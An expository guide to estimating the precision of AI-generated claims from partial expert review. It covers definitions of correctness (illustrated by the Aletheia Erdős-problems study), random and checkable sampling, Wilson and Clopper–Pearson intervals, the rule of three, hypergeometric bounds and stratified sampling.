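# Estimating the precision of AI-generated claims from partial expert review

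## What is being estimated, and what counts as a correct claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce checkable statements faster than experts can check them. These include mathematical proofs, factual assertions in research summaries, and reports of software flaws, which Anthropic's models have filed in bulk. Estimating precision from partial expert review means having experts examine some of these statements to infer what share of the whole set is correct. Auditors check invoices and manufacturers check machine parts in much the same way, and most of their statistical methods apply here. But what counts as correct is rarely disputed for an invoice and is less clear for an AI-generated claim. A proof can be valid and still answer the wrong question, and a report of a software flaw can be accurate but describe something the developers fixed last year.

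Suppose an AI system has searched a large body of software and produced 10,000 reports, each describing one flaw, and experts have time to check 400 of them. Each report is a *claim*, an output that can be checked separately. The *batch* is the complete list of N claims about which someone wants a conclusion, so here N = 10,000. A *verdict* is a reviewer's recorded judgement on one claim. The *review share* is the number of claims reviewed divided by the number in the batch, n/N, which here is 400/10,000, or 4%. *Precision* is C/N, where C is the number of claims in the batch that are correct under a stated definition of correct. If 6,000 of the reports were correct, precision would be 60%. The experts don't observe C, so any statement about the other 9,600 reports must be based on the *reviewed figure*, the share of the 400 that they judged correct.

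Recall is the share of all the true things there are to find that the system found. If the software contains 8,000 genuine flaws and the batch describes 6,000 of them, recall is 75% while precision is 60%. A more cautious system that filed only 1,000 reports, 950 of them right, would have a precision of 95% and a recall of about 12%. Even checking every report in the batch cannot show its recall, because the batch does not include the flaws the system missed.

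### Three sources of error

The precision found in the reviewed sample can differ from the precision of the whole batch by chance. If 6,000 of the 10,000 claims are correct, a random sample of 400 will contain 240 correct claims on average, but 228 or 253 would not be unusual. This error shrinks as the sample grows, and its likely size can be calculated.

Selection bias arises when a claim's chance of being reviewed is related to whether it is correct. Experts who start with the most clearly written reports, or with those the system rated most confident, will probably review claims that are correct more often than average. A larger sample does not remove this bias, and an estimate from 4,000 hand-picked claims can be as far off as one from 400.

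Experts also pass some claims that are wrong and reject some that are right, and they would still do so if they reviewed the entire batch.

The three errors add up exactly. Write V for the share of the sample that reviewers passed, S for the share of the sample that is really correct, A for the share that this way of choosing claims would yield on average over many repetitions, and P for the precision of the batch. Then

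V − P = (V − S) + (S − A) + (A − P),

where the terms on the right are the verdict error, the chance error and the selection error, in that order. Take invented numbers. The batch has a precision of 60%, but the experts favour well-written reports, and choosing in that way yields 70% correct claims on average. This particular set of 400 happens to contain 286 correct ones, or 71.5%, and the experts pass 296, or 74%. The reviewed figure is 14 points too high: 2.5 points from wrong verdicts, 1.5 from chance and 10 from selection. Someone holding only the 400 verdicts sees the 74% and none of its parts. A conventional margin of error addresses only the chance term, which in this example is the smallest.

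All of this presupposes that "correct" has one fixed meaning. Where it does not, P itself moves.

### The study of 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems in his papers. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, launched a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, a team led from Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the full tally of results, including failures.

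Aletheia has a built-in verifier that reads a proposed solution in ordinary mathematical prose and judges whether it is correct. From the 700 problems, the verifier marked 212 responses as potentially correct, and these form the batch. The team did not grade responses to the other 488 problems, and some of those responses may have been correct, so the study provides evidence about Aletheia's precision but not its recall.

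Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then read the candidates to narrow them down quickly, accepting some loss of accuracy if necessary. They left 27 for a smaller group of domain experts, who consulted outsiders when they were satisfied that a solution was correct but unsure whether it was new. In the final count, the reviewers could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212 responses, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the 200 they graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

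The other 50 correctly solved a different problem from the one intended, often a trivial one. Most of these mismatches came from definitions. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions laid out on Bloom's site, and it would interpret a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Problem 75 is an extreme case. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as stated, which was not trivial and which the site had copied faithfully from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's wording was faulty.

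Of the 13 that survived, four contained something apparently new and nine had answers already in the literature. Two of the four (problems 652 and 1051) were complete solutions, and the other two (654 and 1040) each settled one part of a problem with several parts. In five of the nine, Aletheia located a published solution, and in the other four it produced its own argument for something that people later found in print.

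Each successive requirement cuts the precision of the same 212 responses. The shares below follow from the counts that Feng and colleagues give.

| Definition of correct | Responses | Share of the 200 graded | Share of all 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| Also answers the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Also new, at least in part | 4 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Also a complete solution | 2 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

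The review covered all 212, so neither sampling error nor selection contributes to these differences. Switching from the first definition to the second changes the figure by 25 percentage points. By comparison, a random sample of 400 claims from a batch of 10,000 gives an estimate within about five points of the true value 95% of the time, so better sampling cannot make up for a vague definition.

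Some verdicts may still be wrong, perhaps among those made by non-specialists in the quick first pass. Only 27 candidates reached the domain experts, so at least 36 of the 63 technically correct responses must have been dropped in that pass, presumably because the readers saw that the answer was beside the point. If they misjudged Erdős's intention in even three of these, the true count would be 16 and the precision 8%.

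Novelty was the least stable part of the tally. The number of apparently new solutions was once nine. It fell as the team searched the literature, and the team's counts fell further after outside experts saw the solutions privately and again after publication. Feng and colleagues attribute all of the decreases to the literature and none to mathematical errors. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI-assisted mathematics by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), gives the split as five new and eight known, apparently from an earlier version of the study. Any precision figure that depends on novelty therefore needs a date.

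On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. In Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten problems whose published solutions the site had not recorded. Quanta Magazine (2026) counts 111 problems whose status changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and notes that some of the solutions were years old. Bloom also had to decide which version of a problem was the sensible one where Erdős had written ambiguously, so the standard reviewers used to judge Aletheia was partly Bloom's reconstruction.

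Computer-checked proof does not remove the difficulty. In a language such as Lean, a program verifies every step of an argument, and with enough such checking the reviewers could have been certain of the 63. People would still have had to reduce the 63 to 13, because the program verifies the statement as someone encoded it and cannot check whether that is what Erdős meant.

The percentages describe an agent from December 2025 and are a poor guide to what AI can do in mathematics now. Liu (2026) recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances in the plane, a result that many mathematicians consider worthy of a top journal. Even with newer models, though, a valid proof may not answer the intended question.

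### Choices to fix before review

Precision is a proportion of units, so the unit must be defined first. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. Liu reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen within days. Jiang and colleagues, who inspected the catalogue after the withdrawals, count 719 manuscripts and point out that a family may hold a main theorem, its supporting arguments, its consequences and alternative proofs. Precision could be defined over manuscripts or over families, but using families also requires a rule for a family in which one manuscript fails. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which is neither a precision nor a success rate, because OpenAI selected and grouped the outputs before publishing them.

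Using a smaller unit can change the verdict as well as the count. Problem 1040 asks two questions, and Aletheia answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. Feng and colleagues omitted the incorrect answer and listed the problem as a partial solution. This is a limited success if the unit is the problem, but one correct and one incorrect claim if the unit is the individual answer.

Duplicates distort measured precision when correct and incorrect claims repeat at different rates. Suppose a system produces 1,000 reports of software flaws, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. If the 600 correct reports describe only 200 distinct flaws, each reported three times, while the 400 mistakes are all different, precision is 60% by report but 33% by distinct claim (200 out of 600). Precision can instead be lower by report than by distinct claim when a system repeats one misunderstanding in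 hundreds of places. Duplicates should be merged before any sample is drawn, because a claim listed three times is about three times as likely to appear in a small random sample.

Reviewers also need a rule for how much repair a claim can need and still count as correct. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 relied on a theorem that it attributed to a 1992 paper. The team could not find that theorem, and a similar one that does exist has different exponents. The argument worked with the right exponents, and the solution counted as correct. That rule is reasonable for learning whether the idea works, but wrong for judging whether the output can go to a journal unread. Even a written rule will leave some cases to judgement. On problem 1051, five mathematicians split four to one over whether a step was standard enough to leave unproved.

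Claims that are true but already known, or true but trivial, should be labelled separately, because whether they count as correct depends on the use. A company that wants to fix its software benefits from learning about a real flaw even if someone else reported it last week, but a laboratory that presents its system as a discoverer cannot count that flaw. New results can also be trivial. In a second paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the DeepMind group rated three of its four new Erdős results as having negligible novelty and the fourth as having minor novelty. Recording validity, relevance and novelty separately lets readers apply their own definition of a correct claim. It also saves work, because only claims that pass the other tests need a search for earlier publications, which was part of the longest and most arduous step in the Erdős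 study.

The estimate can depend heavily on how "cannot tell" verdicts are counted. Suppose the experts check 400 of the 10,000 reports and find 240 correct and 80 wrong, with 80 undecided. Counting the undecided claims as not shown correct gives 240/400, or 60%, while dropping them gives 240/320, or 75%. Scaled up to the batch, that is the difference between 6,000 and 7,500 real flaws. In general, with c correct, w wrong and u undecided verdicts, the share of the sample that is correct is between c/(c + w + u) and (c + u)/(c + w + u), here between 60% and 80%, assuming the firm verdicts are right. The ratio c/(c + w) equals that share only if the undecided claims are correct as often as the decided ones, which is hard to believe of, say, a flaw that reviewers repeatedly failed to reproduce. Dropping undecided claims also means that reviewers can raise the reported precision by deciding less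 often. If they moved 40 of the 80 wrong claims to undecided, it would rise to 240/280, or 86%, without any change in the claims.

The Erdős study reports that it excluded its 12 ambiguous responses from the percentages. This makes little difference to the share of technically correct responses, which is 31.5% without them and between 29.7% and 35.4% with them, depending on how many are counted as correct. Under the stricter definition, the range is 6.1% to 11.8%, because a few undecided responses can nearly double the figure when correct claims are rare.

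A similar problem arises when an audit mixes suspicions with findings. Jiang and colleagues describe an audit of five collections of formal mathematics problems that raised 4,833 flags, using deliberately broad criteria, and certified 398 defects by machine. The ratio of these counts, 8%, cannot be taken as the audit's precision, because a flag without a certificate may still point to a real defect, and flags and defects need not correspond one to one.

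A precision estimate also depends on its denominator. The choice hardly matters for Aletheia's results on 30 olympiad-style problems, where Feng and colleagues report a score of 95.1% on the full set and 98.3% on the 29 problems for which it returned a solution. On a harder set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems and was right on more than 82% of those. The higher figure is relevant to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but someone deciding whether to buy the system would want the share of all problems solved, which could be around half. In the Erdős study, the 13 correct responses were 48% of the 27 that reached the domain experts, 6.5% of the 200 graded and 1.9% of the 700 problems. Jiang and colleagues object that even the 1.9% is not a proof-success rate, because it mixes new solutions with existing ones that were located and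 assumes that every problem labelled "open" was open. They recommend that research teams disclose the targets attempted, the runs that failed or were excluded, and the denominator behind every aggregate.

A benchmark can fix much of this in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that runs a test on selected Erdős problems, allows each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It lists solutions from its own less systematic attempts separately and does not count them toward any model's score.

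A workable rule for the 10,000 software reports might be to close the list on a stated day, after the team has merged reports that share a root cause, and count all 10,000 remaining entries in the denominator. A claim would be correct if a reviewer could reproduce the flaw on the named version of the software, even if the report had small slips such as a wrong line number. Flaws that were already public would count as correct but carry a mark. "Cannot tell" would count as not shown correct, and its frequency would appear next to the headline figure. Another team could reasonably decide any of these points differently, but it should settle them before the first verdict comes in. Otherwise, whoever writes up the result will be choosing definitions after seeing the percentages.

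## Random samples and confidence bounds

Expert verdicts on 400 claims can support a conclusion about 9,600 claims that nobody has read, provided the 400 were chosen at random. In a *simple random sample*, every possible set of n claims from the batch of N is equally likely. Each claim therefore has the same chance, n/N, of entering the sample, whether or not it is correct or clearly written. If C of the N claims are correct, the sample contains C × n/N correct claims on average, and dividing by n gives C/N, the precision of the batch. The selection error is therefore zero, and if the verdicts are also right, only chance error remains.

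The random draw determines how large that error is likely to be. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 software reports are correct. About 95% of all possible sets of 400 reports contain between 372 and 388 correct ones (93% to 97%). This calculation holds even if some reports are harder to get right than others or the mistakes are related, because the randomness comes from the draw, not from the AI system. Simple random sampling is one kind of *probability sample*, a set of claims chosen by a chance procedure that gives every claim in the batch a known, non-zero chance of review. Other kinds use unequal chances or draw whole groups of related claims, and they need different formulas.

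Picking 400 reports by eye to get a fair mix does not produce a probability sample, because each report's chance of being selected is unknown. Even after a random draw, an expert who spends two days failing to reproduce a flaw may be tempted to swap that report for an easier one, and a few dozen such swaps would reintroduce selection bias. The difficult report has to stay in the sample, marked "cannot tell" if necessary.

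### Making the draw checkable

Outsiders need a reason to believe that the sample was drawn at random. Someone who suspects which claims are weak could run a random-number program many times and keep the sample that seems to contain the fewest of them. If that person knew exactly which claims were wrong, the best of a thousand samples from a batch with 95% precision would be about 98% correct.

Election officials face the same problem when they audit a count by examining a random sample of ballots. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes a public meeting at which people rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of a *seed*, the starting number for a pseudo-random number generator. This program turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always produces the same sequence,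 so anyone with the seed, the program and the list of ballots can repeat the draw. Colorado publishes the seed and the program's code. In Orange County, California, members of the public help roll the dice, and observers can reproduce the sample independently (*Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*).

Some specialists have preferred to select samples with dice alone rather than use a pseudorandom generator. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, argues for using a generator. A generator is much more practical for a large batch. Drawing 400 claims from 10,000 with dice alone would take at least 1,600 rolls, four for each claim, while a generator needs only 20 rolls for its seed.

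For a batch of AI-generated claims, the team first merges duplicates, numbers the remaining claims and freezes the list. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that would change if anyone later edited an entry. The hash does not reveal the claims, which is useful when they describe unpatched software flaws. The team also names the sampling program and its version. It generates the seed last, preferably in front of witnesses, because anyone who knew the seed earlier could work out which positions on the list the program would select and put strong claims there.

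### Three intervals for 380 correct out of 400

Suppose the experts find 380 of the 400 reports correct. The estimated precision is p̂ = 380/400 = 95%. A *95% confidence interval* adds a range around this estimate, computed by a procedure that should capture the true precision in 95% of repeated samples. People often misread the 95% confidence level as the probability that the true precision lies in the one interval they computed.

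The textbook method treats the sample share as if it followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error, and here it is 0.0109. The interval runs from 92.9% to 97.1%.

This method calculates the standard error from the observed share, although the real spread of samples depends on the true precision. The Wilson interval, introduced in 1927, corrects that. It keeps every candidate precision p for which the observed share lies within z standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself:

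|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, whose solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 380 out of 400, the interval is 92.4% to 96.7%. Its centre is 94.6%, below the observed 95%, because the formula pulls the estimate slightly towards one half.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the normal curve. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of correct claims in n independent draws. The lower end is the precision at which 380 or more correct claims would turn up only 2.5% of the time, so it solves

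Σ (400 choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(400 − k) = 0.025, summed from k = 380 to 400.

The upper end is the precision at which 380 or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. Software finds both almost instantly.

| Method | 380 correct of 400 | 400 correct of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.86% to 97.14% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 92.40% to 96.74% | 99.05% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 92.38% to 96.92% | 99.08% to 100% |

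With 20 errors in the sample, the choice of method changes the interval's lower bound by about half a percentage point. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model finds 264 of 300 items that people had identified. The Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%, again slightly lower than the normal-approximation interval.

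### Where the normal interval fails

When all 400 sampled claims are correct, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the normal interval shrinks to the single value 100%. The same happens when all claims in a sample of five are correct. This interval is too narrow, because a batch containing 50 wrong claims would still yield a sample of 400 with no errors about one time in eight.

The normal interval can also fail when the sample contains errors. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains the true value. In one of their examples, restated in terms of correct claims, the true precision is 99.5%. The nominal 95% interval contains that value 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. The drop occurs because, at 592, the interval from a sample with one error lies entirely above 99.5%, though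 only just. About a fifth of samples of that size contain one error or none, and their intervals all overstate the precision.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to check how well the normal approximation works in tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation in large samples.) They generated 80,000 sets of 3 to 100 answers from models whose true accuracy they had fixed. At 100 answers, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals performed well even in small samples.

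Both groups prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper–Pearson for general use. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least as often as stated, but usually by being wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless someone insists on that guarantee. A developer announcing the precision of its own system has good reason to insist on it. With several hundred verdicts, the extra width is small. In the example with 20 errors, the lower ends of the two intervals differ by 0.02 points.

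### Lower bounds for a claim of "at least"

A company's claim that "at least 92% of these reports are correct" is wrong only if the true precision is below 92%. A two-sided 95% interval reserves half of its permitted 5% of misses for cases where the true precision is above the interval, which would not make such a claim wrong. A 95% *lower confidence bound* allows the full 5% for misses where the bound is too high, so over repeated samples it lies at or below the true precision at least 95% of the time.

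The exact lower bound comes from testing candidate values for the precision. If the precision were 90%, a sample of 400 would contain 380 or more correct claims only about once in 5,000 draws, so 90% is too low to be credible. At 94%, this would happen 23% of the time, so 94% is plausible. The lower bound is 92.8%, the precision at which the probability reaches 5%.

*Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the general form of the bound. For X correct claims out of n, it is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters X and n − X + 1. For 380 correct claims out of 400, `beta.ppf(0.05, 380, 21)` in SciPy, a free Python library, returns the bound. It is 0.4 percentage points higher than the lower end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which was 92.4%, but it provides no upper limit. The team should choose between the one-sided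 bound and the two-sided interval before it sees the verdicts.

Approximate methods need more care for one-sided bounds, because in a two-sided interval errors on one side can partly offset errors on the other. The one-sided normal bound for 380 out of 400 is 93.2%, which is 0.4 percentage points too high. The Wilson bound is 92.9%, close to the exact answer, but it can also overstate precision when the true value is near 100%. For a sample of 400 with no errors, the one-sided Wilson bound is 99.33%. If the true precision were 99.3%, such samples would occur about 6% of the time, and the bound would be too high each time. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes Clopper–Pearson as the gold standard among intervals that divide the risk of error equally between the two sides, and notes that the alternatives sometimes cover the true value less often than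 stated.

### Samples with no errors, or only a few

The exact bound is easiest to derive when every reviewed claim is correct. If the precision is p, the chance that n draws are all correct is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives the lower bound

p = 0.05^(1/n).

If all 400 claims in a random sample are correct, the 95% lower confidence bound on precision is 99.25%. For a sample of n claims with no errors, this bound p satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, so ln p = ln(0.05)/n = −2.996/n. When p is close to 1, ln p is almost equal to −(1 − p), so the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which you can work out without a calculator. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a sample of 400 with no errors, it gives 3/400, or 0.75%.

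Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the rule of three when a paper reports no complications. They recommend it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out complication rates above about 5%, but not a rate of 3%.

Turned around, the formula gives the number of clean checks needed to support a target precision p:

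n = ln(0.05)/ln(p), rounded up.

A target of 95% needs 59 checks, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485. A target of 99% needs 299. Quality Digest, a magazine for manufacturers, also gives 59, under the name "success run theorem", and notes that the formula assumes a very large lot.

The target precision and the confidence level are easy to confuse, and swapping them gives the wrong sample size. Collins imagines a client who wants 90% confidence that a system is 95% reliable, and answers that 29 runs without a failure, or 46 with one, are enough. Those numbers are correct for 95% confidence in 90% reliability. A system that was only 95% reliable would complete 29 clean runs 23% of the time, so 29 clean runs give the client only 77% confidence. The client needs 45 runs with no failure, or 77 with one.

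A plan that fails at the first error is fragile, so the table shows how many checks are needed to allow for a few errors. Each entry is the smallest sample for which the exact lower bound, at 95% confidence, reaches the target.

| Errors found | To support 90% | To support 95% | To support 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |
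| 4 | 89 | 181 | 913 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The smallest sample is often a poor choice. Suppose the true precision is 97% and the team hopes to show that it is at least 95%. A sample of 59 can show this only if it contains no errors, and the chance of that is 17%. If the team checks 208 claims and allows up to five errors, its chance of success rises to 41%. If the true precision is 99%, the chance is 55% with 59 checks and 98% with 208. A team that expects its precision to be only just above the target needs a much larger sample than either of these.

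The team also has to choose a row in advance. If it plans for 59 checks, finds one error and then continues to 93, it has given itself two chances to pass. A batch with a precision just under 95% would then pass about 7.5% of the time, compared with 5% under a single plan. Methods for repeated looks at the data have to account for this increase.

### Why the size of the batch matters so little

The binomial distribution treats each draw as independent, as if the experts returned every report to the pile and might draw it again. In practice they review each report once. The exact distribution for a sample of this kind is the *hypergeometric*. If the batch holds C correct claims among N, the probability that a sample of n contains exactly x of them is

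(C choose x) × (N − C choose n − x) / (N choose n).

The numerator counts the samples with x correct and n − x wrong claims, and the denominator counts all possible samples.

Sampling without replacement multiplies the standard error by the *finite-population correction*, √((N − n)/(N − 1)). For a sample of n = 400 claims from N = 10,000, the factor is 0.98, which reduces the error by 2%. The reduction is small because removing one claim barely changes the mix of the thousands that remain, so the draws are almost independent. The next table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for a sample in which 95% of the claims are correct.

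| Batch size | Claims reviewed | Review share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | ±6.6 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4% | ±2.1 points |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% | ±0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | ±1.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.04% | ±2.1 points |

In the first three rows, the review share is constant while the margin falls by a factor of ten. In the second and last rows, the share differs by a factor of 100, but the margin is the same to one decimal place. Readers therefore learn a good deal about the quality of an estimate from the number of claims checked, and almost nothing from the percentage. A sample of 400 from a million claims is not too small just because it is a tiny fraction, although critics may still have a point about how someone chose the 400.

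Correcting for batch size reduces the number of checks needed in small batches. To support a precision of 95% in a batch of 100, experts have to rule out six or more wrong claims. If six were wrong, the chance that a random sample of 39 would include none of them is just under 5%, so 39 checks are enough if they find no errors. A batch of 10,000 requires 59 such checks, the same as an unlimited batch.

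A bound on precision gives a bound on the number of correct claims. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) estimates the number correct by multiplying the sample share by N, which here gives 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500. Multiplying the Clopper–Pearson lower bound by 10,000 gives 9,281.7, and since the count must be a whole number, at least 9,282 claims are correct at 95% confidence. The hypergeometric calculation raises this to 9,287. The experts have already reviewed 380 of these, which leaves at least 8,907 correct claims among the 9,600 that nobody read.

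The hypergeometric bound comes from the same kind of test as before, applied to whole numbers. If the batch contained 714 wrong claims, the probability of finding 20 or fewer errors in the sample would be just under 5%. With 713, it would be just over 5%, so 713 is the largest credible number. For two-sided intervals, Bartroff, Lorden and Wang developed a method that yields the smallest possible intervals on average (*Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, 2021) and released it as an R package, hyperMCI.

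A sample of 400 reports with no errors supports a precision above 99%, but it is still compatible with 73 wrong reports in the batch. Maintainers who must investigate every report may find 73 false alarms tolerable, but 73 wrong lemmas could do far more damage if later proofs relied on them.

### This batch and the system's future outputs

All of these bounds apply to 10,000 particular reports, but a buyer may care more about the next 10,000. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2026, draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a particular benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals are wider for the population because they must also account for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. A difference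 between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark's questions but not for the wider population.

Suppose experts review all 10,000 reports in a batch and find 9,500 correct. The finite-population correction is √(0/9,999) = 0, so if the verdicts are right, the batch's precision is exactly 95%, with no sampling error. NIST would still attach some uncertainty to a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, because the model may answer the same question differently on another run. That uncertainty does not apply to the batch's precision, because the system has already filed the reports.

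Even the complete batch is only a sample of what the system might produce. If future reports come from the same process and errors are independent across reports, 9,500 correct out of 10,000 gives a lower bound of 94.6% on the system's long-run precision. With only 400 reports checked, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 92.8%. The finite-population correction does not apply to future outputs, no matter how much of the current batch experts have reviewed.

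The condition that future reports come from the same process as this batch is much harder to satisfy than anything the batch calculation requires. Random selection justified that calculation whatever the reports were like, but nobody can randomly sample reports that do not exist yet. The next codebase may use a different programming language, or the developer may update the model. Mistakes with a common cause also weaken the evidence. If one misunderstanding produced 300 of the 500 wrong reports, precision in the next batch could change by three percentage points depending on whether that misunderstanding recurs.

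In the Erdős study, 13 of Aletheia's 200 graded responses answered the intended question. Treating the 200 as independent draws from a larger supply of similar problems gives a Wilson interval of 3.8% to 10.8% for Aletheia's precision on that supply. But the team had tried every problem then marked open on the site, so there was no larger list for those 200 to represent. Whether the interval describes another collection of problems depends on how closely those problems resemble Erdős's, which mathematicians would have to judge.

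## Stratified samples and claims that fail together

A simple random sample doesn't use what a team already knows about its claims. In the batch of 10,000 software reports, the AI system may have rated its confidence in each one, and the low-rated reports are probably wrong more often. Reviewing only those would produce selection bias. Stratified sampling lets experts review a larger share of the doubtful reports without that bias. The team divides the batch into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the batch.

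### Estimating precision from strata

Each group is a *stratum*, a part of the batch that the team defines before review and samples separately. Every claim must belong to exactly one stratum, and the team must know how many claims each stratum holds. It can divide the batch by the system's stated confidence, by field, by the severity of the reported flaw, or by kind of claim (such as a calculation or a summary of earlier research). Strata improve the estimate only if precision differs between them, so sorting claims by the weekday they arrived probably wouldn't help. The verdicts must not influence the sorting. If the team moved a claim from "high confidence" to "low" after an expert rejected it, the high stratum would look better than it is.

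Suppose the system rated 7,000 reports high, 2,500 medium and 500 low, and experts reviewed 400 of them as follows.

| Confidence | Reports | Reviewed | Correct | Precision in sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 200 | 196 | 98% | 0.70 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 150 | 135 | 90% | 0.25 |
| Low | 500 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.05 |

Write N_j for the number of claims in stratum j, n_j for the number reviewed, p̂_j for the share of those that are correct, and w_j = N_j/N for the weight. The estimate for the batch is

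p̂ = Σ w_j p̂_j = 0.70 × 98% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.1%.

Pooling the verdicts instead gives 361/400, or 90.3%. That figure is nearly four points lower because low-confidence reports make up 12.5% of the sample but only 5% of the batch.

The strata have separate random draws, so their variances add:

Var(p̂) = Σ w_j² (1 − n_j/N_j) s_j²/n_j, where s_j² = p̂_j(1 − p̂_j) × n_j/(n_j − 1).

The term in the first bracket is the finite-population correction for each stratum. The three contributions are 0.0000469, 0.0000355 and 0.0000110. They sum to 0.0000934, and the square root of that sum gives a standard error of 0.97 percentage points. Using the normal approximation, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 94.1 − 1.645 × 0.97 = 92.5%. Half of the variance comes from the high-confidence stratum because its weight is large, even though its reports are the most reliable.

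A simple random sample of 400 from a batch with the same precision would have a standard error of 1.15 points, and the experts would need to review a random sample of about 560 to match the stratified result. Stratifying also gives a separate precision estimate for each stratum. A software maintainer deciding whether to open the low-confidence reports can use the 60% estimate for that stratum, although with 50 reviews its Wilson interval runs from 46% to 72%.

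### Dividing the reviews among the strata

Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of reviews. Proportional allocation gives each stratum reviews in proportion to w_j, its share of the batch. Neyman allocation also gives more reviews to strata with a more even mix of correct and incorrect claims. One more review in stratum j reduces the variance by about w_j²S_j²/n_j², where S_j = √(p_j(1 − p_j)) measures how mixed the stratum is. Moving a review to a stratum with a larger reduction would lower the variance, so at the best allocation the reductions are equal and n_j is proportional to w_jS_j.

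If the true precisions are 98%, 90% and 60%, then S is 0.14, 0.30 and 0.49, and the designs compare as follows.

| Allocation of 400 reviews | High | Medium | Low | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strata | varies | varies | varies | 1.15 points |
| Proportional | 280 | 100 | 20 | 1.08 points |
| Equal | 133 | 133 | 134 | 1.07 points |
| Neyman | 198 | 152 | 50 | 0.96 points |

The split of 200, 150 and 50 in the worked case was almost exactly Neyman's. The gain from proportional allocation has a simple source. The variance of a single verdict splits into two parts,

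p(1 − p) = Σ w_j p_j(1 − p_j) + Σ w_j(p_j − p)²,

which here are 0.0482 and 0.0073. The second part reflects differences between strata, and proportional allocation removes it, because the sample can no longer contain too many low-confidence reports by chance. That is 13% of the total, so the improvement is modest.

Equal allocation does about as well as proportional in this table only by luck. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the same designs on data where equal allocation does much worse. They gave language models 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and asked each model for an answer and a probability from 1 to 100 that the answer was right. Because the test has an answer key, they knew each model's true accuracy and could simulate an audit that revealed only some of the verdicts. They sorted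 the answers into five bands of stated confidence, merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers, and repeated each simulated audit 5,000 times.

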